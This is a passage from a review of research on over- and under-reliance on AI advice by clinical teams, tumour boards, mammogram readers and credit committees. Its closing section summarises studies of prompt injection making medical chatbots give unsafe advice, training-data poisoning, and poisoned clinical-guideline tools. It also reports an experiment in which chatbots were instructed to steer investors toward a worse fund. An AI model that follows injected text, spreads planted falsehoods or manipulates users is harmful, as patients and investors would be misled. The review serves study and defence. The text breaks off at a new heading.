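By the stricter definition, over-reliance was 14%, because the dermatologists kept 86% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. The simpler formula could put it as high as 56%, since they ended up wrong in 625 of the 1,115 judgements with wrong advice. But in 543 of those 625, they had been wrong before they saw the advice. Some of the errors in the X-ray experiment may likewise have had nothing to do with the advice.

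Under-reliance was the larger problem. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by one percentage point, to about 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had accepted all the advice. The scoring explains part of this gap, because Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved only partway towards the correct answer could get no credit. But the mean weight of advice was only about 0.1, so most answers barely moved. Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its correct advice and also gave up more of their own correct answers.

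Majority voting would make such a group even less likely to change its answer. If three dermatologists shared the same wrong first answer and each independently accepted correct advice 10% of the time, a majority would accept it in about 3% of cases. If all three were right at first, a majority would accept wrong advice in about 6% of cases.

Doctors with less specialist knowledge may be easier to mislead. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. The dermatologists may have done better because of their expertise, but they had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

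### Colleagues' doses and an AI's dose

Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 fictional patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, a dose from an AI, or the AI's dose with a simple explanation. The AI was an older system trained on intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012.

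| Advice shown | Mean change in fluid dose | p-value | Mean change in vasopressor dose | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.872 | 0.04 mcg/kg/min | 0.201 |
| AI dose | 90 ml/h | 0.002 | 0.05 mcg/kg/min | 0.010 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.007 | 0.05 mcg/kg/min | 0.002 |

Only the AI's effect was statistically significant, but the experiment does not establish that doctors give more weight to an AI than to their colleagues. The p-values come from comparing each kind of advice with no advice, not the AI with the peers. Nagendran and colleagues also note that the two kinds of advice are not directly comparable, because the peers' doses were real prescriptions and differed in size from the AI's.

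Suppose a doctor would normally give 200 ml/h. If her peers gave 250 and she copies them, her dose rises by 50 ml/h. If the AI suggests 400 and she moves halfway toward that, her dose rises by 100 ml/h. Her weight of advice is 1 for her peers and 0.5 for the AI, although the AI's advice changed her dose more.

Compared with no advice, a suggestion below the usual dose made the doctors' doses vary less, and a suggestion above it made them vary more. Members of a team that sees a high suggested dose might therefore start their discussion further apart than if they had seen none. Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment measures how much the advice influenced the doctors, but not whether they relied on it too much or too little.

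None of the four conditions showed the peers' doses and the AI's dose together on screen, as a shared interface might. When the doctors rated how useful this would be, trainees gave higher ratings than senior doctors (2.98 against 2.39 on a five-point scale). Such ratings are a weak guide to behaviour, because in the same experiment, how useful doctors found the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

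### Doctors' accounts of a herd effect

For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), Kuang, Fong and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore, where an AI system had been sorting chest X-rays since January 2025. When the AI rated an X-ray as normal, the doctor could act on it before a radiologist's report arrived. When the AI rated it as abnormal, a radiologist reported on it the same day. Radiologists eventually read every X-ray.

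Two doctors described social proof, in which colleagues' use of an AI tool influences a doctor's own use of it. One told a focus group that there was "this herd effect" and that if many people were not using the tool, "I might probably be influenced not to use it". The other, interviewed alone, said that if the rest of the team found the AI useful, "it lends more credibility and I want to use it more". Social proof could therefore weaken trust in the tool in the first doctor's clinic and strengthen it in the second's. A third doctor objected that wide use does not make a tool correct, and said that she would be the one calling the patient back.

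Colleagues also passed on stories of the AI's successes, such as a collapsed lung it had detected. Such a story is evidence that the AI can work, but not of how often it fails. Endorsement from radiologists carried particular weight, and one doctor explained that radiologists had taught the clinic's doctors to read X-rays. Some took the institution's backing as a sign that the tool was safe.

These interviews show that some doctors notice their colleagues' influence, but they don't show how common or strong that influence is. The doctors were discussing whether to use the tool at all, and someone who starts using it because colleagues do may still reject its rating of a particular X-ray. The doctors knew that a radiologist would check every image later, which made relying on the AI less risky than it would be for a team without that check. They may also have softened their criticism because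 the interviewer was a physician and one of the investigators had overseen the AI's introduction, though that investigator stopped attending after two sessions.

### Agreement between AI and tumour boards

Tumour boards decide as a group, but most research on them doesn't measure reliance. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies with 23,158 patients. AI output matched board decisions, guidelines or ordinary clinical practice in anywhere from 23% to 99% of cases. Most of the studies were retrospective and compared AI output with decisions already on file. Wu and colleagues also excluded studies that looked only at how AI influences behaviour, so their review could not have found all the evidence on reliance.

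In *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, researchers ran an AI system the day before each tumour board met and did not show the board its output. The board and the system agreed on 53 of 64 cases (83%), even though the board could not have relied on the system's advice. If a similar board saw the advice and agreed with it in 93% of similar cases, the extra 10 percentage points would be evidence of reliance.

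Agreement can also change for reasons unrelated to how much a board relies on AI. One study in the review covered metastatic colorectal cancer in South Korea, where insurers began to pay for newer biologic drugs. Doctors started prescribing them, but Watson for Oncology, an IBM system, kept recommending older chemotherapy, and agreement fell from 64% to 20%.

Random assignment does not solve this problem if the board never sees the advice. ADBoard, a trial in Berlin, planned to assign 1,200 liver-cancer patients either to an ordinary board or to one with an AI system. According to the trial's protocol, *Concordance of a decision algorithm and multidisciplinary team meetings* (Ng, Oehring and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary board discusses every patient. The AI processes its share of the cases only after the meeting, and the researchers record its recommendations only for the study. The trial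 can therefore test how well the AI reproduces a board's decisions, but not whether its advice changes them. The trial team does not appear to have published results by October 2026.

OncoDoc2, a system that leads users through breast-cancer guidelines as a decision tree, provides better evidence of influence. In a study of 316 cases, Wu and colleagues report that the share of French tumour-board decisions that followed the guidelines rose from 79.2% before the system was introduced to 93.4% afterwards. Since OncoDoc2 recommends what the guidelines recommend, its advice probably led the boards to some decisions they would not have reached alone.

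However, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as new staff, easier cases, or more attention to guidelines because researchers were watching. Following a guideline also isn't always right for the patient. Boards using another decision-tree system, Oncoguide, sometimes departed from its advice for reasons that included the patient's age, other illnesses and enrolment in a clinical trial.

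*Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline-based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026) reports on a procedure in which a board and an AI each produced a plan, and the board met again if the plans differed. Within six months, doctors had changed the diagnosis or treatment plan of 28% of patients whose cases went to a board alone and 15% of those whose cases went through the combined procedure. It is unclear how the researchers assigned patients to the groups, and a second meeting might have helped even without an AI. The study included only newly diagnosed patients aged 20 to 60 without other serious illnesses, so it excluded the frail, older patients whose treatment an oncologist might question.

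Specialists on the same board probably respond to AI advice differently. One American study in Wu and colleagues' review compared how often oncologists' choices for 88 breast-cancer patients matched Watson for Oncology's recommendations with and without access to the system.

| Oncologist's field | Match without Watson | Match with Watson |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Other solid tumours | 66.7% | 86.7% |
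| Blood cancers | 60.7% | 88.5% |
| New to breast cancer | 62.5% | 87.9% |

The breast-cancer specialists' rate of agreement with the AI did not change, while the other groups' rates rose by 20 to 28 percentage points. The rise may well have improved the other groups' decisions, since it brought their rates closer to the specialists'. But it also means that on a board with one breast specialist, her colleagues' agreement with the AI adds little evidence that the AI is right.

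Much of this research concerns old technology. Of the 59 studies, 26 examined Watson for Oncology, and the 15 on language models mostly tested versions of ChatGPT up to GPT-4o. Newer systems may give better advice, which would change how useful it is to follow.

### Double reading of mammograms

In some breast-screening programmes, two specialists read each mammogram, and a discussion or a third specialist settles any disagreement. This is a small group decision with a record of each person's first opinion. According to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, the second reader in the UK may or may not know what the first decided.

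Studies of AI in this process suggest that radiologists give it less weight than they give each other. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial of 2021 and 2022, radiologists discussed suspicious mammograms together to decide which women to recall for more tests. They recalled a smaller share of women when the AI had raised the first suspicion than when a radiologist had. Yet Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 25% of the women recalled after the AI and one radiologist had flagged them had cancer, compared with 2.5% of those flagged by two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers as seeing "differential reliance" on AI and colleagues.

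These figures suggest that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's suspicions than on their own. If they had used the same standard for both, cancer might be about equally common among the women recalled in each group. But the rates could differ even under a single standard, because the AI may flag a mixture of obvious cancers and obvious false alarms, while radiologists flag many borderline images. Radiologists would then recall few of the women the AI had flagged and still find cancer in many of them. To prove under-reliance, researchers would need to know how many of the women who were not recalled had cancer.

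A retrospective British study had some of that information, because it followed women for years after screening. According to its summary on cancer.fr, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a set of 50,000 women. With an AI as the second reader, the final decisions were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also overruled it on some cancers that doctors diagnosed only later, between screening rounds or at the next one. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* acknowledges this problem with the company's own system and describes it as a matter of building specialists' trust in AI.

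The arbitrators were probably rejecting findings they could not see for themselves, much as the student teams discounted facts that only the chatbot had. This is unfortunate in screening, where an AI is most valuable when it detects a cancer too subtle for the radiologists. More trust in the AI might not solve this, since it could also lead arbitrators to accept more false alarms.

Radiologists also reject many AI warnings in routine practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme with a "safety net", an alert that prompts a radiologist to look again at an examination the AI flags as suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In the AI group, radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations to a consensus discussion although the AI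 had tagged them as normal, and 20 of these led to a cancer diagnosis.

The value of having two readers depends partly on when they see the AI's opinion. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read the same mammograms twice, six weeks apart, once without AI and once with its scores and markings on the images. The second reader never knew the first reader's decision, but in the AI session both saw the same AI output. After the consensus discussion, they correctly cleared more healthy women with AI than without it (86% against 67%) but caught fewer cancers (75% against 81%). One explanation is that low AI scores led both readers to miss the same cancers, which would be a correlated error. The result may not apply to ordinary screening, because only three radiologists took part and the sample contained far more cancers than usual.

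In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The AI's result became available only in the consensus meeting, where radiologists also discussed any examination with the AI's highest risk score. Of the 115 cancers in the study, 10 were found through the AI alone, so a group of radiologists can act on a suspicion that neither of the first two readers had. The study does not show whether they would have done so more or less often if they had seen the AI's result from the start.

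### Rank and silence in cancer meetings

A tumour board brings together people of very different rank, unlike mammogram readers, who have similar training. Studies of cancer meetings without AI show that some members have much more influence than others. *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* describes a colorectal team in which several disciplines joined the discussion but the surgeons alone made the decision. In a gynaecological team, nobody announced the decision in 4% of cases.

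In such a team, the majority-vote formula does not apply. How often the team follows the AI depends on the surgeon and on what the others are willing to tell him. Suppose he would follow wrong advice 40% of the time, and in half of those cases a nurse knows something that would change his mind. The team's over-reliance falls to 20% if she always speaks up, but only to 30% if she speaks up half the time.

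Nurses often have less say in these meetings than doctors. *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings* reports a recurring pattern in which senior physicians and the biology of the disease dominate, while nurses' contributions and patients' other illnesses and personal circumstances get too little attention. *The role and synergistic mechanisms of clinical nurse specialists* reports that 52 of 79 healthcare institutions in China left specialist nurses out of their core cancer teams, and that teams adopted nurses' opinions only 23% as often as physicians'.

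This matters for AI advice because when a standard recommendation is unsuitable, the reason is often the patient's other illnesses or personal circumstances. The person best placed to notice that the AI has overlooked something may therefore have the least influence. Lower-ranking staff can sometimes still correct a decision. In *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, a specialist nurse's comment led the team to review a patient it had been about to discharge.

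*The cancer multi-disciplinary team from the co-ordinators' perspective* reports a British survey of the staff who organise cancer team meetings. Nearly half said that disagreements did not happen very often, which could mean either that team members agreed or that junior members kept quiet. Because junior doctors might keep quiet in front of their supervisors, Kuang and colleagues did not put them in the same focus groups.

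Researchers do not appear to have tested whether speaking order affects tumour boards' decisions. The cascade model suggests that it would, especially if a senior surgeon endorses the AI's recommendation first, since anyone who disagreed would also risk the surgeon's disapproval.

### Whole clinical teams

No study appears to have randomly assigned whole clinical teams to receive right or wrong AI advice. In the closest study, *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 physicians and nurses working with an AI in simulated intensive care. In the higher-performing teams, members who got more information from the AI also proposed more new hypotheses and spoke up more. Members who got more information from human colleagues did less of both, regardless of how well their team performed.

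That could mean an AI makes it easier to question a colleague, perhaps because a nurse can cite its output instead of relying on her own authority. But the study was observational, so it is equally possible that teams already inclined to speak up also asked the AI more questions. The study measured how the teams communicated, and speaking up can spread a wrong AI suggestion as well as challenge one.

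Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that medical simulations still use AI as a tool to support the scenario, when clinicians need to practise working with it as part of a team. Simulation would also let researchers give teams wrong advice without endangering patients, but finding enough teams would be difficult. Detecting a rise in over-reliance from 53% to 68%, the difference between individuals and groups in the COMPAS experiment, would take about 160 teams in each condition if every team decided one case. The 180 clinicians in the intensive-care study would make up only 45 teams of four. With so few teams, each would have to judge many cases, and members who found some of the advice to be wrong might become more suspicious of the rest.

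## Studies of financial advice, lending and investment

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, describe how credit committees decided on loan applications at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. Each committee consisted of the loan officer who had visited the applicant, the officer's boss (the branch manager), and one or two credit specialists. The officer had collected most of the information in person, for example by counting the tables a restaurant served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. Nobody else at the meeting could check such figures. The committee could approve the loan, change its amount or length, or reject it. If members could not agree, they referred the application to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information.

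AI output can enter such a meeting as a risk score in the application file, as a forecast of the borrower's sales, or as part of a memo that a colleague drafted with AI. An investment committee, which decides what a fund or company buys, could receive forecasts of returns in the same ways. Members can see that a score comes from a machine, but they may not know which judgements in a memo came from the AI and which from the colleague who signed it.

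No published experiment appears to have given whole credit or investment committees both correct and incorrect advice from a modern AI system. The nearest evidence is a trial of an older statistical score in BancaMia's committees. Other studies tested bank customers, online investors and loan officers, who each decided alone.

### A statistical score in real credit committees

Paravisini and Schoar ran their trial for four months in eight of BancaMia's branches. A consulting firm had built a score that predicted default from the information in the application file, so it contained nothing the committee could not have worked out for itself. When a committee began to discuss an application, a research assistant randomly assigned it to one of three procedures:

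- **No score:** The committee decided as usual.
- **Score first:** The committee saw the score before discussing the application.
- **Decision first:** The committee made a provisional decision, knowing that it would then see the score and could change its mind.

Without a score, committees spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each application and decided 89% of applications. With a score, they left about 40% fewer applications undecided and spent 16% longer on each application. The extra time went mainly to applications that were already slow to evaluate. Automation bias should instead have shortened the reviews, since committees would have checked less.

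Under the decision-first procedure, about three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before members saw the score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that expecting the score gave members a stronger incentive to use what they already knew. They suggest that members may have worried about looking like poor evaluators, or felt safer making a decision that a score could later justify. The remaining quarter presumably came from committees that were undecided until the score appeared. These committees may have used it to break a tie, much as some groups in the COMPAS experiment used the machine's prediction.

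Committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing the score. The score summarised information the members had just discussed, so it would rarely have surprised them. They also rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score, so there were few close calls between approval and rejection where seeing a score could have changed their decision. Deciding first may also protect a committee from relying too heavily on a machine, but the other two explanations are simpler.

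Paravisini and Schoar found that defaults fell and loans became more profitable in the eight branches, compared with similar branches that had no scores. The trial did not measure over-reliance, but lending would probably have got worse if committees had followed the score and ignored what the loan officer knew about the borrower.

By the third month, committees were reaching decisions as often on applications without a score as on those with one. Paravisini and Schoar think that members had learned to estimate the score from the file. A score can therefore influence a committee even when members don't see it, so an experiment that shows a team AI advice on only some cases may underestimate the effect of the advice. Unlike this score, a modern AI system could add information that nobody at the meeting has, or give arguments for a decision.

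### A banker's endorsement of AI advice

When a colleague presents AI output to a committee in a memo, the colleague's name may change how much the others rely on it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested for a similar effect among customers of a large German savings bank that was considering offering personal loans as an investment.

Yang and colleagues first trained an AI on more than a million past loans. Its default predictions were correct for 73% of new loans. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers then assessed ten loans each, before and after seeing the AI's risk rating. Their final recommendations were about as accurate as the AI's and matched them in 70% of cases. For each loan, the researchers used the advisers' most common final answer as the advice of a banker working with AI.

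They then recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten real past loans, and decided once before and once after receiving advice. A lottery selected some customers to receive the actual outcome of one of their decisions. Customers saw a recommendation and a risk rating, which the researchers presented in one of three ways:

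- Forty-five customers learned that the advice came from an AI.
- Forty-two learned that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI.
- Forty-three received the same advice as the second group, but the researchers presented it as the banker's alone.

On four of the loans, the AI and the banker working with it gave identical advice. Customers followed this advice 79% of the time when they thought a banker had been involved and 68% of the time when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

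The estimated increase was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, and only the increase for riskier loans was statistically significant. The gap between the two estimates is small compared with their uncertainty, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that people want a human adviser more when the risk is higher. A later online experiment found the same pattern.

Customers who thought the banker had worked alone followed the advice at least as often as those who knew about the AI, so an expectation that the two would catch each other's mistakes does not seem to explain why customers followed it. In the online experiment, Yang and colleagues gave 87 people identical advice and told all of them that it was right about 70% of the time. The banker's involvement raised agreement by about 7 points, although participants had earlier guessed that bankers were right less than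 70% of the time. Informational influence therefore does not explain the result well.

Yang and colleagues attribute the banker's effect mainly to emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser. Participants who reported more of this trust followed the advice more often, but accounting for it reduced the effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, leaving most of the effect unexplained. Participants also reported their trust after making their decisions, so following the advice could have increased it. The banker's effect resembles the extra weight that people gave to equally accurate human clinicians in the diagnosis experiment by Zhong and colleagues.

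On the four loans with identical advice, customers followed the advice more when the banker was involved, even though the banker added no new recommendation or rating. This was not quite social reinforcement, because the customers did not know whether the banker had accepted or changed the AI's advice. If the same happens in a credit committee, an analyst who repeats an AI score in a signed memo could make colleagues rely on it more without giving them any new evidence. Colleagues can question the analyst, though, and they know more about lending than the bank's customers did.

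Greater reliance probably helped these customers, because seven of the ten recommendations were right. If they followed both right and wrong advice 15.5 percentage points more often, their share of good decisions would have risen by about 6 points. Yang and colleagues report a much larger benefit, a 45% higher payoff, calculated from the logarithm of the payoff plus one. This measure gives total losses great weight. If a default cost a customer the full €100, avoiding it in 8% of decisions would produce the 45% figure but raise the average payoff by only €8.

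### Chatbots that promote a better or worse fund

The bank's customers saw only a recommendation. A chatbot can also argue for its recommendation, and its provider may profit from the user's choice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested chatbots with people who had to choose between two index funds.

Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. Both funds tracked the same fictitious index, but one charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Which fund was better therefore depended on the amount invested, regardless of how the index performed. With 50 units per period, the first fund leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units before growth, and the second leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. With 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so the second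 is better.

In an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 300 investors chose a fund without advice, and 64% of them chose the better one. Another 1,800 exchanged messages with an adviser before choosing. A third of them messaged a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a third messaged the same chatbot presented as their bank's, and the rest messaged another participant. The researchers randomly decided which fund each adviser would promote. They instructed the chatbots to promote it and paid the human advisers a commission if the investor chose it.

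| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Human without professional experience | 80% | 49% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of investors choosing the better fund by 24 percentage points when it promoted that fund and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers raised the share by about 16 points and lowered it by about 15. Assuming the advice pushed nobody toward the fund it didn't promote, the neutral chatbot misled 46% of the investors who would otherwise have chosen the better fund, and the human advisers misled 23%.

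A known conflict of interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that a participant playing the bank had a bonus that depended on their choice, but they did not know which choice would earn it. They followed the advice about as often as investors using the neutral chatbot. A warning that named the fund the bank preferred might have had more effect.

Human advisers were less persuasive than AI even when promoting the better fund, so any reluctance to push a bad product can't fully explain the gap. Greubel and colleagues found that ratings of each conversation's persuasiveness accounted for much of the difference, but they used GPT-5 mini to produce the ratings, and it may favour its own style of argument. In a smaller test with people who said they worked as financial advisers, the gap narrowed but did not close.

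These results may be compatible with those of the savings-bank experiment, even though human involvement made advice more influential there. The savings-bank customers saw only a recommendation and a rating, and on some loans only the stated source differed. In the fund experiment, the adviser's arguments differed too. A person's name may therefore make an AI recommendation more influential when it comes without arguments, even if an AI argues better than most people. Both effects could occur in a committee if a chatbot privately persuades an analyst, who then presents its argument as his own.

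Discussion might protect a committee choosing between these funds, because members can prove which one is better, as with the logic puzzles. Most lending decisions can't be proved right in this way. Suppose three people have each consulted a neutral chatbot that promoted the worse fund, and each independently has a 34% chance of choosing the better one. A majority vote would choose the better fund only 27% of the time. If one member with the right answer could always convince the others, the group would choose it just over 70% of the time.

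### Loan officers and managers deciding alone

Loan officers may notice signs that an algorithm is wrong. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators judged loan applications with an algorithm's recommendation. They varied how much information the evaluators had and whether the evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. The combined decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

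In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu explains that seeing the reasons for a recommendation did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their corrections more accurate. They rejected fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default. The improvement depended on when evaluators disagreed, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. They judged better when to disagree if the factors behind a recommendation seemed to contradict one another.

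A shared dashboard that shows a credit committee only a score would hide those contradictions. If it also showed the reasons, a member who noticed a contradiction could point it out to the others. But the committee might also accept a plausible explanation more readily after a respected colleague repeated it. The evaluators in the experiment worked individually, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

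An experiment reported in FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* examined whether people ask for AI advice at all. Participants played managers choosing a new machine or a new employee, and could pay a small amount to see an algorithm's recommendation. About 50% requested the recommendation when choosing a machine and about 20% when choosing an employee. After reading an explanation of the algorithm's benefits, participants requested it at about the same rate for both decisions.

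Participants read in that explanation that the company's management considered asking for the advice advantageous. Some may therefore have asked because they thought their employer wanted them to, which would be normative influence. Almost 80% of those who asked took the advice into account, but people who pay for advice probably value it more than those who find it on a shared screen.

Better evidence on professionals may come from *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a trial that Su (2025) registered. A random group of a bank's loan officers would get an AI assistant trained on the bank's past lending. The trial was due to run until 30 September 2026, and part of its purpose is to find out when officers follow the assistant and when they ignore it. It compares individual officers, so it would not show how a committee responds to the same advice.

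### Common models across firms

Banks that use the same AI model can also make the same mistake without their staff ever meeting. If the model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, their committees could all approve too many restaurant loans, which would be a correlated error across the market. Herding within a team usually means that members see and copy one another, but firms in a market can appear to herd when each is responding separately to the same input.

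Suppose each of ten banks uses a model that has a 10% chance of misjudging a given industry. Each bank's committee follows wrong advice 60% of the time and makes no other mistakes. The table shows how often at least five banks would misjudge the industry.

| Models used by the ten banks | Committees follow wrong advice | Average share of banks making the error | Chance that at least five make it |
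|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 60% | 6% | 0.02% |
| One shared model | 60% | 6% | 8.3% |
| One shared model | 40% | 4% | 3.7% |

Sharing a model makes a widespread error hundreds of times more likely, but no bank would notice the danger in its own records because the average bank's error rate stays the same. Reducing over-reliance within each committee lowers this risk, but even at 40% over-reliance, it is far higher than with independent models.

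Li (2026) reports in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and others have raised concerns about firms sharing AI models, data and providers. Li tested whether a shared interface could create similar risks, using simulated markets in which all the borrowers were AI agents. In each of 15 rounds, an agent could borrow to buy more of a digital token, sell tokens to repay debt, or do nothing. The tokens served as collateral for the loans.

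Li ran 12 pairs of markets with 15 agents each. In one market of each pair, all the agents saw the three options in the same order, while in the other the order varied from agent to agent. The order contained no information about which option was best, yet markets where every agent saw borrowing first ended with 58% more debt than those where all saw repayment first. In a simulated shock, lenders' losses were about four times as large.

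Averaged over all the orders, markets with a shared order took on almost exactly as much new debt as those with mixed orders, but the amount varied about twice as much between shared-order markets. One would expect this if the agents' biases added up when they saw the same order and largely cancelled out when they saw different ones.

The market's borrowing limit blocked more than half of the difference in borrowing that the order would otherwise have caused. But agents who saw borrowing first also repaid less, and no rule required them to repay more. The agents also affected one another through prices, because each purchase raised the value of everyone's collateral and let others borrow more. Firms can influence one another in this way without knowing what the others have decided.

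Using several models did not guarantee independent decisions. Li divided agents equally among three families of language models, but agents from one family bought 86% of the tokens purchased on credit, and those from another never traded. A regulator who counted the models in use would have overestimated how varied the decisions were.

The simulation used small language models and included no human staff. Larger models may be less sensitive to the order of options in a menu, and a loan officer could reject a strange recommendation. The simulation also does not show how many real banks share a model or an interface.

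If committee members judged an application before seeing the score, this would reduce herding across the market only if they then overruled some of the shared model's mistakes. A bank cannot tell from its own loans whether its competitors are making the same errors, but a supervisor could find out by testing different banks' models on the same past loans.

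## How false information could spread through a display the team shares

A flaw in a shared AI model can mislead several banks at once, and a false item on a shared display can do the same to every member of a committee. Suppose a woman with breast cancer has a weak heart, but a note in her record describes her heart function as normal. The mistake could affect her treatment, and spread further, in six steps:

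1. The false note enters her record through a slip or deliberate tampering.
2. An AI system summarises the record for the tumour board, repeats that her heart function is normal, and recommends a drug that can damage the heart.
3. The shared interface shows the summary to everyone at the meeting.
4. A surgeon endorses it by remarking that her heart is fine.
5. The others count his remark as independent support, although he has only read the screen.
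6. The minutes list normal heart function as the board's finding, and both staff and the AI read the minutes before her next treatment.

A credit committee could go through the same steps with a false report that a borrower has won a large contract.

Researchers have studied most of these steps, but usually one at a time and with people or AI systems working alone. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against human-AI decision-making, argues that earlier research wrongly assumes people decide independently of what the AI has already told them, and that this assumption limits understanding of how attacks spread through teams.

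### Errors that doctors copy forward

False information spreads through medical records even without AI. Doctors often write a new note by copying an old one and editing it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that about half of the text in more than 100 million notes from one American health system duplicated earlier notes on the same patient. Most of the duplicated text may well be correct, but copying preserves mistakes too.

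In 2012 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published a case titled *Sloppy and Paste*. An emergency doctor saw "PE" in the history of a man with chest pain, took it to mean a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and ordered a scan to look for another. The man had never had an embolism. The letters had stood for "physical examination" in an old note, and later notes had carried them forward as part of his medical history.

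Mistakes copied from earlier notes seem to cause only a small share of diagnostic errors. Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) examined 190 diagnostic errors in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*. Doctors had pasted an earlier note into the record of the visit in 7.4% of cases, which contributed to the error in about a third of those, or less than 3% of the total. The true share could be higher, because a reviewer can recognise a copied mistake only if the correct fact appears elsewhere.

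### AI systems that repeat false details

An AI that summarises records could display a copied mistake on the tumour board's screen. Omar and colleagues (2025) tested for such repetition by putting one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist, into each of 300 patient descriptions. Six language models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model and its instructions.

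*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes this one as unlike real practice because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. That objection is fair when estimating how often AI makes mistakes in ordinary use, but less so when considering tampering. An ordinary false entry, such as "normal heart function", could also be harder to detect than an invented test because the wording would not look wrong to an AI or a doctor.

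In a larger study, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the claims came from social media, 300 simulated cases, and real discharge notes in which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted mistakes in discharge notes more often than those in social media conversations. HealthExec quotes study co-leader Eyal Klang as saying that for these models "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

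Trusting a hospital's notes more than social media is generally sensible, but a summarising AI reads little except those notes, so most of the false information it receives will be in the form it is most likely to accept. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* found that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with some exceptions. Newer systems may therefore repeat fewer absurd claims, but even a better model can't tell from one note that a plausible result is false.

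False information can enter through other sources as well:

- **Instructions to the model.** Prompt injection means adding text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulated conversations with patients, injections led three commercial models to give unsafe advice in 102 of 108 trials, as *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports.
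- **Training data.** *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a model's training text. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language tests did not change. A hospital that relied on those scores would have noticed nothing.
- **Clinical guidelines.** *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* sets out a test with 500 simulated cases, in which models must choose between an authentic guideline and an altered one.

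A false note in one woman's record endangers only her, but an altered guideline or model could mislead the board about everyone with the same disease. All of these tests measured what the models wrote or chose. No clinician read the results, so the tests don't show whether people would notice the false information.

### Misleading explanations

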